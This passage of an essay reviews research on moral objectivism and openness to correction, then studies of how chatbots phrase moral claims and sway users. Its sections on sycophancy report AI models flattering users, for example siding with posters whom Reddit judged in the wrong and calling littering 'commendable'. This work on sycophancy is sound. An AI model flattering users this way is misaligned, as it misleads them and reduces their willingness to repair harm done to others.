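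Bex-Priestley replies that the problem remains even for people who aren't so certain. Suppose one of Nadia's beliefs is stable, though she doesn't know it. As an expressivist, she must still accept that *if* it is stable, it is true. An objectivist would reject this, so quasi-realists cannot say everything that objectivists say.

Bex-Priestley, who is sympathetic to expressivism, doesn't think this is a serious loss. Nadia can still think that any of her moral beliefs might be false, though she can't think that she is incapable of correcting the false ones.

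In *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman (2014) asks why smugness is a vice. People who disagree have to live together, so they should not demand more openness from others than they are willing to show themselves. Quasi-realists can follow this rule as well as anyone. Lenman then imagines clever aliens whose morality is so different from ours that arguing with them would be useless, and he sees no point in calling them wrong.

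That conflicts with the judgments of many participants in Sousa and colleagues' experiments, who called even an alien wrong about a random stabbing. Gamester limits the concession to fundamental disagreements between *reasonable* outlooks, and argues that in those cases it is indeterminate who is right. Assisted dying could be such a case if reasonable people would still disagree about it after every improvement to their outlooks, and neither side would then have a definite mistake to discover.

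I think this dispute matters more for the nature of moral truth than for the experience of correction. If Nadia's error is stable, no change she would count as an improvement could lead her out of it, so no adviser could correct it in a way she would accept at the time. This holds even if objectivism is correct. Hypnosis might bring her to the right answer, but she would not have endorsed the change as an improvement.

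### If no moral claim is true

Error theorists think there are no moral facts, so they deny that most moral corrections replace a false belief with a true one. Suppose a user believes that doctors have a duty to offer assisted dying, and a chatbot persuades them that doctors have a duty to refuse it. According to error theorists, both beliefs are false, even if the change feels like a discovery to the user.

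An error theorist can agree with the reply that assisted dying is permissible if "permissible" means only "not wrong", much as an atheist can agree that working on a Sunday is not a sin. But an error theorist would have to say the same about robbing a bank, so the user would have learned nothing specific about assisted dying.

People could still discover other mistakes in their moral thinking. An astrologer can correct a client who thinks someone born in November is a Libra, because the client is mistaken about the rules of astrology, even though star signs reveal nothing about character. Similarly, an adviser could show a user that they had misunderstood their church's teaching or overlooked a conflict between their own principles.

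Lu suggests that if error theory is true, moral reflection could still examine what moral statements are for and judge moral practices by their effects, such as whether they promote cooperation. A user might learn that a rule against assisted dying protects frail patients less than the user had thought. That would be a factual correction like Maya's. An error theorist would agree that Maya learned something true about pigs, but would say the moral premise she combined it with was false.

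## How objectivists respond to being told they are wrong

Under most of these views of morality, people can discover that a moral belief they held was mistaken. Their willingness to do so is a psychological question, and believing in objective moral truth could plausibly increase or decrease it.

If you think your train leaves at 9:15 and a friend says 9:50, you have a reason to check the timetable, because there is a fact about when it leaves. If you prefer tea and your friend prefers coffee, there is nothing to check. By the same reasoning, people who think morality is objective should take more interest in someone who disagrees with them than people who see only a clash of preferences, since even a confident objectivist may have overlooked something. Goodwin and Darley point out that philosophers have often written as though this were so.

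If you have just checked a timetable and a friend disagrees with you about what it says, you will probably conclude that your friend misread it. An objectivist who is sure of a moral belief may likewise treat the belief as fact and any disagreement as the other person's mistake. A subjectivist can disagree with someone without thinking that either of them is mistaken.

Both predictions start from the belief that one side of a disagreement must be wrong. A person is open to correction only if they also think they might be the one who is wrong.

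### Judging the person who disagrees

Goodwin and Darley doubted the first prediction because of how students in their 2008 experiments had explained the disagreements. Students who gave objectivist answers tended to repeat their own belief, express disbelief that anyone could reject it, or find a moral defect in the other person. One student who gave a more subjectivist answer instead suggested that the other person might be "a radical hedonist" and that the student's own approach was more utilitarian.

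Goodwin and Darley also tested the two predictions more directly. For each ethical disagreement, participants said how comfortable they would be with the other person as a room-mate, what they thought of that person's character, and whether they could give up their own belief. More objectivist participants were less comfortable with the other person, more likely to say that he or she was "not a moral person", and less likely to think they could change their own minds. A follow-up study with slightly different measures had the same results, which held after the researchers controlled for how strongly participants agreed with each belief. *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others* had similar findings. According to Uttich and colleagues, its participants judged their opponents less moral, and found it harder to imagine interacting with them, when they disagreed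 about a claim they considered objective.

These results favour the second prediction, but only the question about giving up a belief concerns correction. Someone might refuse to live with a defender of bank robbery and still listen to that person's arguments. People answering the question about belief are also predicting their own behaviour, and a "no" does not always show a closed mind, since most people who say they could never come to approve of robbing banks are probably right.

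### Whether objectivists overlook reasons for doubt

Goodwin and Darley suspected that objectivists were less likely to think of reasons why someone might doubt their beliefs. They tested this with a puzzle that has no moral content. In a stack of five blocks, the second from the top is green and the fourth is not. Is a green block definitely on top of a non-green block?

The answer is yes, although it is tempting to say you can't tell because you don't know the colour of the third block. Finding the answer requires working through both possibilities. If the third block is green, it sits on the non-green fourth block. If it isn't green, the green second block sits on it.

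Participants who solved the puzzle tended to give less objectivist answers about ethics (a correlation of .36). Scores on a questionnaire about the need for a definite answer did not reliably predict objectivism, so objectivists don't seem to be simply people who dislike ambiguity.

In a follow-up study with more puzzles, Goodwin and Darley asked half the participants for their gut reactions to the questions about objectivity and told the other half to be as rational and analytic as possible. The correlation was .59 in the first group and .05 in the second, a difference they had not predicted. The analytic group was not less objectivist on average, which counts against the explanation that the instruction prompted people to think of reasons for doubt they would normally have missed.

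Fisher, Knobe and colleagues tested this more directly in *The influence of social interaction on intuitions of objectivity and subjectivity* by making people consider the other side. Half of the 199 online participants answered questions about abortion, gun rights and the teaching of evolution as they thought an opponent would, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The other half answered for themselves. All participants then rated how far they agreed that at least one side must be wrong. The two groups averaged 4.48 and 4.47 out of 7, so taking an opponent's perspective made no difference. However, someone can predict an opponent's answers without finding any good reason for them.

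### Intolerance and strength of agreement

Some philosophers, called moral abolitionists, want people to stop making moral judgements, partly because they think these judgements make people intolerant. In *Should morality be abolished?*, Wright and Pölzler (2021) suspected that the intolerance comes from treating moral issues as objective.

In their first study, 159 online participants sorted 15 issues into personal choices, social conventions, moral issues and scientific facts. They also completed a disagreement measure that separates objectivists from cultural relativists. The researchers then asked about tolerance, including whether participants would be friends with someone who disagreed, seriously consider the opposite view, or publicly shame someone for the behaviour in question.

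Participants were more intolerant about moral issues than about conventions, but only when they treated the moral issue as objective.

However, participants who treated more moral issues as objective also held stronger views and expected more agreement from their communities. Wright and Pölzler therefore estimated how well each factor predicted intolerance, holding the others constant. They repeated this in a second study of 251 people, which used simpler questions and a more balanced set of answers. In the table, 0 means no relation.

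| Predictor of intolerance | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treating moral issues as objective | .12 (not significant) | .23 |
| Strength of agreement or disagreement | .58 | .49 |
| Expected agreement in one's community | .16 | .22 |

Strength of agreement was the best predictor of intolerance in both studies, while objectivism predicted it independently only in the second. Objectivism could still matter indirectly if it makes people hold their views more strongly, as Wright and Pölzler assume. But people might instead treat a belief as objective because they hold it strongly, and a survey taken at one time can't show which comes first. Tolerance may also affect objectivism. Moss and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing people's tolerance of other groups reduced their belief in objective morality.

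The intolerance score is only a rough guide to whether people are open to correction. Only one of the questions was about seriously considering the opposite view, and several were about people who do the act rather than people who defend it. A participant who wouldn't support a friend for selling children on the internet counted as less tolerant, but this is little evidence that the participant would resist correction.

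Wright and Pölzler thought that humility might reduce the intolerance, and tested this in a third study of 100 people. Those who scored higher on a humility questionnaire were less intolerant (a correlation of -.32), and were less willing to shame or shun people even over issues they treated as objective. This fits the idea that objectivists differ in how readily they accept that they might be the one who is wrong, although the study didn't test whether humble objectivists change their minds more often.

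### Moral conviction and persuasion

Someone can hold a view strongly without seeing it as a moral matter. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012), in *Opposing torture*, give the example of a person who hates the idea of eating insects and thinks it is important never to do so. Psychologists use "moral conviction" to mean the sense that an attitude reflects one's core beliefs about right and wrong. They usually measure it by asking people how strongly their feelings about an issue are connected to those beliefs.

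Moral conviction is also distinct from objectivism. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of .50 between moral conviction and perceived objectivity across 21 issues in three studies. That correlation is substantial, but it is still compatible with some people having one without the other. A relativist might feel that her opposition to assisted dying is central to who she is, and still think that people in other cultures are not mistaken to accept it.

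Unlike most studies of objectivism, research on moral conviction has examined how people respond when an authority or a majority contradicts them. One case was the US Supreme Court's 2006 ruling that upheld states' ability to decide whether to legalise assisted dying. According to Skitka and colleagues, moral conviction about the issue was a better predictor of whether people accepted the ruling than their earlier opinion of the Court. Opponents with strong moral convictions considered the ruling unfair and non-binding, however legitimate they had thought the Court beforehand. If people respond to chatbots in the same way, a chatbot's reputation for impartiality will not persuade the users who care most about an issue. But rejecting a court's authority over a law is different from rejecting an argument about what is right.

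Aramovich and colleagues studied the influence of a majority on 163 students who had already said they opposed torturing suspected terrorists. Each student joined an online group that was supposedly about to hold a discussion, but the other four members were fictitious. The student saw either all four support torture, or three support it and one slightly oppose it. The student then had to state an opinion to the group, and afterwards gave one in private.

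On a scale from -3 (strongly oppose) to 3 (strongly support), the students averaged -2.28 before the experiment, -0.20 in front of the group and -0.23 in private. In front of the group, 80% expressed less opposition than they had before. Students with stronger moral convictions changed their positions less, even after the researchers controlled for certainty, the importance of the issue and religious conviction.

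In the torture experiment, most students changed their positions substantially under pressure, and moral conviction correlated with support for torture at only -.21 in front of the group and -.23 in private. Skitka and colleagues write that moral convictions seem to "inoculate" people against this sort of pressure, but that word is too strong for these results.

The experiment also doesn't show whether any of the students felt corrected. Their private answers suggest they were not just being polite, though they had stated an opinion moments earlier and may have wanted to be consistent. The group gave no reasons. A student might have concluded that torture was more defensible than they had thought, or merely that they had been too confident.

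People's statements about how they would respond to disagreement can also be misleading. Aramovich and colleagues describe earlier research by Hornsey and others in which students with strong moral convictions said they were *more* likely to speak out after learning that most fellow students disagreed with them, but the students' behavior did not show this effect. Goodwin and Darley's finding should therefore be treated with caution, since they too asked people to predict their own reactions.

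### Arguing to win or to learn

The studies of intolerance treat objectivism as something a person brings to a disagreement. Fisher and colleagues tested whether the way people argue changes how objective an issue seems. They paired online participants who disagreed about controversial topics and had them discuss three of these topics in a chat room for four minutes each. They told some participants that the exchange was highly competitive and asked them to try to outperform the other person. They told others that it was highly cooperative and asked them to learn as much as they could.

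After each discussion, participants rated how much they agreed that when people hold opposite views, at least one side must be wrong. Those who had tried to win agreed more than those who had tried to learn. The same difference appeared in three further experiments, in which participants only wrote down their position for a reader they expected to engage with.

| Experiment | Participants | Average when arguing to win (1 to 7) | Average when arguing to learn (1 to 7) |
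|---|---|---|---|
| Live discussion | 130 | 4.24 | 3.39 |
| Expected exchange | 213 | 4.76 | 4.33 |
| Expected exchange, asked whether there is "an objectively true answer" | 250 | 5.33 | 4.85 |
| Expected exchange, anonymous ratings | 250 | 4.65 | 4.08 |

The differences are modest but consistent, between 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations. The third experiment makes it unlikely that cooperative participants were just reluctant to call someone wrong. Greater confidence doesn't explain the effect either, because the two groups in the second experiment were equally confident. Their positions also did not differ significantly.

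Fisher and colleagues conclude that people start out fairly objectivist about controversial topics and become less so when they try to learn. They base this on another 100 people, who rated the topics without discussion and averaged 4.44, close to the competitive group's average in the live discussions. But Moss and colleagues object that these people were a separate sample, and that nobody measured participants' views before and after a discussion. In the second experiment, the cooperative group averaged 4.33, also close to 4.44, which could suggest that competition raises objectivism instead. That comparison is no more reliable, because that experiment used only some of the topics. The difference between trying to win and trying to learn is well supported, but it is still uncertain which of the two changes people's views.

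In these experiments, a wish to learn from opponents went with a weaker belief that there is an objective answer. We might expect the opposite if objectivism made people want to learn from their opponents. Moss and colleagues find the result puzzling, since a person who thinks there is no objective answer has less reason to look for one. Perhaps people who set out to learn want to understand the other person's view rather than find out which view is true.

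A friendly, cooperative conversation may make people more willing to listen to a moral correction, but also more inclined to think that both sides can be right. Someone who changes their mind while thinking this way may feel that they now see things differently, not that they were mistaken.

### Which issues are likely to close people's minds

The second prediction is better supported so far. Objectivists judge their opponents more harshly and say they are less likely to change their own minds, and no study described here found them more open. The evidence is strongest for people who combine objectivism with a firmly held view, which is much more common on some issues than others. In Wright and Pölzler's first study, 62% of participants gave objectivist answers about selling children on the internet, compared with 18% about helping terminally ill patients to end their lives. In the second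 study, the figures were 81% and 29% with one set of questions and 51% and 22% with another.

Objectivism is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people resist correction about assisted dying. Moral conviction may be a more common reason, as the reactions to the Supreme Court ruling suggest. A relativist who cares deeply about the issue could be just as hard to persuade as an objectivist.

The first prediction is most plausible for people who think there is a right answer but aren't sure what it is, such as someone torn about assisted dying after watching a parent's last illness. They have a reason to seek out arguments, and accepting one would hurt their pride little. Goodwin and Darley controlled statistically for strength of agreement, but they didn't study these people separately. A fair test would give a good argument to unsure objectivists and unsure relativists, then ask both groups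 whether they thought they had been mistaken.

The opponents in all these experiments were people, or participants believed they were. Some of the reactions would make little sense with a chatbot. Nobody has to share a room with one, and saying that it "has no values" might be a plain description rather than an insult. An objectivist who would normally blame a disagreement on the other person's bad character would need a different explanation. They might decide that the chatbot's makers had biased it or, if they thought it was well informed and impartial, that they themselves were wrong.

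## How chatbots state moral claims and whether users see them as objective

Whether an objectivist blames the chatbot or themselves for a disagreement could depend on how the chatbot words its claim and whether they think chatbots are impartial.

### Ways of wording a moral claim

A chatbot could put the case for assisted dying to a user in at least four ways:

| Wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Flat verdict | Assisted dying is permissible. |
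| Verdict with a reason | Assisted dying is permissible, because patients may decide how their own lives end. |
| Attributed view | Many ethicists think assisted dying is permissible. |
| Question | You think a patient may refuse a ventilator. Why may she not ask for a drug that ends her life? |

A flat verdict that assisted dying is permissible has the same grammar as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and it gives the user nothing to examine except its source. A user who changes their mind because of it is deferring, whether or not they notice. If the chatbot adds a reason, such as that patients may decide how their lives end, the user can consider whether they agree with it. The statement that ethicists hold this view is a factual claim about them, and it could be true even if assisted dying is wrong. A question contains no verdict, so a user who spots a conflict in their own beliefs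 has found it partly for themselves. But a question can also steer people, because whoever asks it chooses which conflict to point out.

Putting "I think" in front of a moral verdict might make it sound like an opinion. It could also make the verdict seem less certain without making it seem less objective, since people say "I think the capital is Canberra" when they are unsure of a fact. Nobody seems to have tested how any of these wordings affects whether people think a moral question has a right answer.

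Real replies are often harder to classify. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much. They put 3,027 requests for personal advice to 11 models and compared the replies with human ones. They sorted the replies into four types, described in a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025): explicit endorsement of what the user had done or planned to do, explicit rejection of it, implicit endorsement (for example, helping without comment), and neutral. Depending on the model, between 57% and 86% of replies neither explicitly endorsed nor explicitly rejected the user's action, compared with 69% for human advisers.

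Implicit endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality. When two trained students sorted 800 replies into the four categories, they agreed on only 49% of them. Agreement rose to 84% when the researchers looked only at explicit endorsements and rejections. If trained readers often can't agree on whether a reply has taken a side, ordinary users may not notice when one has.

A chatbot's choice of words can also express a moral judgment. One person in the preprint planned to make a man wait for a video call without saying how long or why. Google's Gemini called this "deliberately passive-aggressive", while OpenAI's GPT-5 replied, "It's okay to set that boundary." Like Stevenson's "old maid", each phrase both describes and judges. Anyone who accepts that the plan is a "boundary" has already accepted most of GPT-5's judgment that it is okay.

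Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a university news article about the research, gives another example. A user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. "Unconventional" makes a two-year lie sound like a breach of custom. Goodwin and Darley's students generally treated conventions as less objective than ethics, so the word could lead a user to see the question of whether the lie was wrong as less objective.

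### Which questions OpenAI wants its models to answer plainly

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a rule that sorts questions much as Goodwin and Darley sorted statements. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should rely on the position with the strongest scientific support. If a user mentions liking anchovy ice cream, the model should chat about that and respect the user's taste. If a user asks a moral question such as "Should euthanasia be legal?", the model should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it should clearly state that fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong.

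This is the October 2025 version of the rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record further updates in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither announcement mentions a change to this rule, but both updates included small edits that OpenAI did not list.

OpenAI wants a straightforward reply wherever there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", including on questions that don't involve human rights violations. Its sample questions include whether tall people should be allowed to play sports and whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and the approved answer to both is yes. Whether it is okay to rob a bank to pay for a holiday is presumably also a question that should get a straightforward reply.

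On other questions, a chatbot can break the rule as easily by reporting that others hold a moral view as by asserting the view itself. When a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, OpenAI rejects a reply that adoption "is often considered the better choice". The reply leaves out who considers it better, and OpenAI objects that its moralistic tone might alienate people with good reasons for going to a breeder.

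OpenAI's examples fall in much the same order as lay people's judgements. Wright and Pölzler's participants, for instance, were far more objectivist about selling children on the internet than about assisted dying. But people can condemn something without hesitation and still be unsure whether its wrongness is a fact, as Uttich and colleagues found with slavery. OpenAI's rule is consistent with that finding, because a model can state that slavery is wrong, as an expressivist could, without implying anything about what makes it wrong.

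OpenAI does not clearly commit to a view of morality elsewhere either. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that models often work in areas where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". A relativist could take this to mean that there is no single correct answer, while an objectivist could take it to mean that there is one but some people reject it.

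A rule differs from lay judgement mainly in that it has to treat each question as either settled or open, whereas people disagree about which questions are settled. To someone who thinks assisted dying is plainly and objectively wrong, a balanced reply treats a settled matter as open. OpenAI acknowledges that its approach may be controversial because a model may stay neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong. The euthanasia example also involves the law. Someone can think that assisted dying is wrong and that the law should still allow it, and a user who asks about a dying parent may want to know only whether it is wrong.

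Users who get a plain answer about slavery and a list of perspectives on euthanasia might also infer that slavery is a matter of fact and euthanasia a matter of opinion. Beebe found that students became slightly less objectivist about ethical claims after thinking about how much people disagree, which gives this idea some support. If it is right, a reply that is impartial between supporters and opponents of assisted dying could still nudge users towards thinking that neither side is mistaken. Researchers don't seem to have tested this.

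The rules alone also don't establish what users read. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow them, and other companies can build products on OpenAI's models and give them a point of view. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the approved reply to a user who asks whether it believes in affirmative action is a flat "No." OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. It has promised never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but a user of another company's chatbot may have no way of telling whether a verdict was the model's default or came from the developer's instructions.

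### Verdicts on people's own conflicts

Many moral questions concern personal conflicts, such as who was in the wrong in a quarrel with a sister, rather than public controversies. Cheng and colleagues focused on these personal questions, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that the person behaved badly in every case, but the 11 models sided with the person in 51% of cases on average.

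One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. A Reddit user explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable". The models also took the user's side more often than people did when giving general advice. By the preprint's counts, among replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done, the models endorsed it about 87% of the time on average, and humans 39%. These figures are from 2025, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so current models may behave differently.

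Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans to test how such verdicts affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in one of four Reddit conflicts. In one of these, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, and the news reaches his brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Participants then read a reply telling them they were either in the right or in the wrong. They wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, rated from 1 to 7 how right their behaviour had been, and said how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change.

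In the first experiment, the researchers also varied whether the reply was warm and chatty or neutral and machine-like. In the second, they used only the neutral versions and told participants that the reply came from either an AI or another person, although AI had written all of them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

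| Experiment | Participants | Difference in feeling right (flattering minus critical) | Difference in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, AI or human label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the style nor the label significantly affected these judgements. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

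Cheng and colleagues describe the results as effects of flattery, but their experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. The critical replies could have lowered people's sense of being right as much as the flattering ones raised it. The researchers considered using neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. A chatbot that tries not to take sides in a quarrel by saying nothing about the user's behaviour may therefore still seem to approve of it.

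The critical replies are the closest thing in these experiments to moral correction. In the live conversations, participants who had talked to the critical model rated their behaviour at about 4.2 out of 7 on average, just above the middle of the scale (a figure inferred from the reported difference of 1.04 points, or roughly 25%). So even after a conversation with a model that judged their behaviour unacceptable, the average participant didn't rate themselves as clearly in the wrong. This may have been reasonable, because the researchers had deliberately chosen conflicts in which either side might have a point. The critical model would also have condemned participants who had done nothing wrong, and any of them who felt corrected were misled.

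### Whether an objective adviser has more influence

In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues also measured how objective participants thought the adviser was. Participants who saw the adviser as more objective gave judgements that matched its advice substantially more closely, with a wider gap between those who received flattering replies and those who received critical ones. The coefficients for this widening were 0.72 for feeling in the right and −0.52 for willingness to repair the relationship, compared with 1.55 and −1.04 for the overall effect of flattery.

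This finding concerns source objectivity, because participants judged the adviser's objectivity, not whether there is a fact about who was to blame for a ruined Christmas.

The result is also a correlation. The researchers controlled which verdict participants read and what they were told about its source, but they only measured perceived objectivity. They probably measured it after participants read the reply, because the second experiment followed nearly the same procedure as the first, where participants gave all their ratings after reading. If so, the influence could have run in the other direction.

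The researchers found that the gap in how right participants felt, between those told they were right and those told they were wrong, was widest among people who saw the adviser as objective. This could happen even if perceived objectivity influences no one, because people who accept a verdict may then describe its source as objective. Participants who called the adviser objective would then be the ones who felt especially right or especially wrong, depending on what they were told. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to change how objective the adviser seemed, for instance by telling some participants that it had a connection to the other person in the conflict.

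Cheng and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is more dangerous because people tend to see machines as more objective than humans. The AI label tests this indirectly. If they are right, replies labelled as AI should have influenced people more than the same replies labelled as human, but the label had no detectable effect. Their suggestion could still be right if people thought the AI more objective but trusted it less, and the two effects cancelled out.

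Stanford's account of a second result about objectivity goes further than the evidence supports. According to Stanford, participants reported that flattering and critical AIs were objective "at the same rate", which suggests that users could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. In the preprint, this kind of comparison comes from a few sentences that participants wrote about their impression of the AI after the conversations. The researchers used GPT-4o to count how many participants mentioned that the AI was objective, fair or unbiased. The share was 7% after flattering replies and 8% after critical ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

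These are unprompted remarks, not ratings, and more than nine in ten participants in each group made no such remark. Cheng and colleagues call the analysis limited because people may have thought the AI objective without mentioning it. Each participant also encountered only one kind of AI, so nobody had to tell the two apart. The examples the researchers gave GPT-4o to guide the count suggest that people may have meant different things by such remarks. One writer was pleased that the AI had not immediately taken the user's side, and another found it sympathetic and its guidance "free from bias". The first was praising the AI's willingness to disagree, while the second may only have been glad of the support.

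### Distrust of chatbots that disagree

PsyPost, in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, reports on experiments in which participants talked to chatbots that agreed or disagreed with their attitudes. When asked directly, participants tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The experiments appear to come from a 2025 preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues on politically polarising topics, which Tech Policy Press summarises in *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*.

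If people respond the same way to moral disagreement, they will see a chatbot as least impartial when it contradicts them, which is when they would need to see it as impartial to feel corrected. Conversations with the disagreeable chatbots still made participants' attitudes less extreme and reduced their certainty. People can apparently be influenced by a source they call biased. They might say it wore them down or gave them something to think about, but it would be strange for them to say that a neutral party had pointed out a mistake.

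Some people are wary of AI moral advice even when they agree with it. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies with a total of 2,604 people, comparing reactions to human and AI advisers on moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one man off a footbridge to save five others from a runaway trolley. A utilitarian adviser, who judges acts by their overall consequences, would say yes, while a non-utilitarian one might say that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences.

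In the first study, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom saw both utilitarian and non-utilitarian advice, from either human or AI advisers. Across the four studies, people trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and they particularly distrusted advisers, human or AI, who gave utilitarian advice. They also expected AI to make utilitarian decisions. Even participants who agreed with an adviser's decision expected to disagree more often in future if the adviser was an AI.

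Given that last result, people may be less likely to treat a chatbot's disagreement as evidence that they are wrong, since they learn little from it if they already expect the chatbot to reason in a way they dislike. However, we can't infer from this expectation how they interpret the disagreement. An objectivist who expects to disagree with an AI expects it to get moral questions wrong, while a relativist may only expect its standards to differ from their own.

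Participants in Cheng and colleagues' second experiment rated identical replies as better when they thought a person rather than an AI had written them, and their moral trust in the adviser was about a point higher. But the replies influenced them just as much whether they were attributed to a person or an AI, so a low opinion of AI advisers is weak evidence that people will ignore their advice.

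Measuring trust is also a poor substitute for measuring source objectivity. The questions about moral trust covered whether the adviser was moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and whether it had integrity and goodwill. A user could easily think that a chatbot has no goodwill towards anyone and conclude that it must be impartial. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a study of attitudes to ranked-choice voting, suggests that trust and belief in a machine's objectivity can even have opposite effects. Participants who already trusted AI were less susceptible to biased information from it, while those who held "machine heuristic" beliefs (that machines are more accurate and less biased than people) were more susceptible. Many people know little about ranked-choice voting, so the pattern may not hold for moral questions on which people have firm views.

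Users may not have a single opinion about how impartial a chatbot is. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critic of their work, Cheng and colleagues point out that people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outside opinion. Someone who has spent an hour using a chatbot to sharpen a complaint about a neighbour has treated it as an ally. If they then ask it whether the complaint is fair, they may take the answer as a neutral judgement or as an ally's support.

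### From an objective source to an objective claim

None of these ratings, including those of how right participants' behaviour had been, shows whether participants thought the moral question had an answer independent of anyone's view. Suppose a participant in the Christmas scenario rates the announcement at 3 after a critical reply, but would otherwise have rated it at 5. People with different views of morality could all give this lower rating. An objectivist could mean that the announcement was wrong all along, a cultural relativist that it broke their society's norms, and a subjectivist that it fell short of their own standards. An expressivist would give the lower rating because they now disapproved of the announcement more.

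People would move more easily from source objectivity to claim objectivity if they thought of moral truth in terms of impartiality. Myers and Everett mention that some writers have compared artificial moral advisers to the "ideal observer", an idea from a 1952 paper by the philosopher Roderick Firth. On this theory, roughly, an act is right if a completely impartial observer who knew all the facts would approve of it. Someone who thinks this way has a reason to care whether a chatbot is impartial, because they see impartiality as part of what makes a judgement correct. They would also need to believe that the chatbot has the relevant facts, and in a quarrel it usually has only what one side has typed.

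Ideal observer theory ties moral truth to how an ideal observer would react, even if no such observer exists, so philosophers can dispute whether it counts as objectivism. People can also value impartiality even on questions of taste, such as what colour to paint a kitchen.

Zheng and colleagues asked people about moral objectivity itself and about how often they sought moral advice from chatbots, but how often people seek advice doesn't show how they took a particular verdict. A user who thinks there are moral facts may consult a chatbot to find them, to hear the other side, or to get help with a message they have already decided to send.

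## How AI advice changes moral judgments

A chatbot's answer to a moral question may change what people think, whatever their reason for asking. Researchers usually test this by giving people advice for one side or the other and seeing whether their judgements follow it.

### A laptop promised to an uncle

Suppose you agree to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then discover that someone online would pay $300. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas like this, in which self-interest conflicts with what someone owes to others. Participants moved a slider between −50 (the selfish option) and 50 (the altruistic one) to show what they thought the person should do.

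In the first study, 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. For the laptop dilemma, some participants read that the extra $100 could pay for new equipment or education, and that the uncle would probably understand. Others read that keeping the promise would build trust and bring more satisfaction than the money. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy.

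People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. As in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the label on the advice had no detectable effect on this difference, even though participants rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable.

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) also found, in four studies, that AI and human advice had similar effects. In one study, people who had already made a decision were much less likely to stick to it if the advice they then received opposed it, whether the adviser was an AI or a person. By contrast, *A moral Turing test* (2026) found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written. But participants often couldn't tell who had written a justification, and people who agree with one may be more inclined to guess that a human wrote it.

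Even if the label doesn't matter, people might give more weight to a chatbot that has proved useful. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, 490 people answered a dilemma and then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI on other problems. It gave one group sensible replies and the other group useless ones. When someone in the second group asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the useless advice at −33 and the sensible advice at 38 on a scale from −50 to 50.

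Participants then saw the original dilemma again, with advice that they thought AdviceAI had just written but that came from the first study. They moved towards the recommended option, and the chatbot's record had no detectable effect on how far they moved.

Priya, the objectivist in the earlier calculation, gave an adviser's verdict more weight the more often she thought the adviser was right. These participants don't seem to have done anything similar. Perhaps they looked only at the reasons, which can be good even when they come from a bad adviser.

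Landes and colleagues tested this explanation in a third study by changing the reasons. All 663 participants answered a dilemma, received selfish advice from AdviceAI, and answered again.

| Advice | How it continued in the laptop dilemma | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | The extra $100 could be useful, and your uncle will understand | About 10 points more selfish |
| No reasons | A neutral restatement of the dilemma | 6.9 points more selfish |
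| Absurd reasons | Laptops can become sentient and may feel underappreciated if sold for $200 | 6.9 points more altruistic |

The first figure is estimated from the combined average for the first two groups, whose changes did not differ significantly. In *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) likewise found that 1,269 people accepted advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whether the adviser was a chatbot or a human. They suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma.

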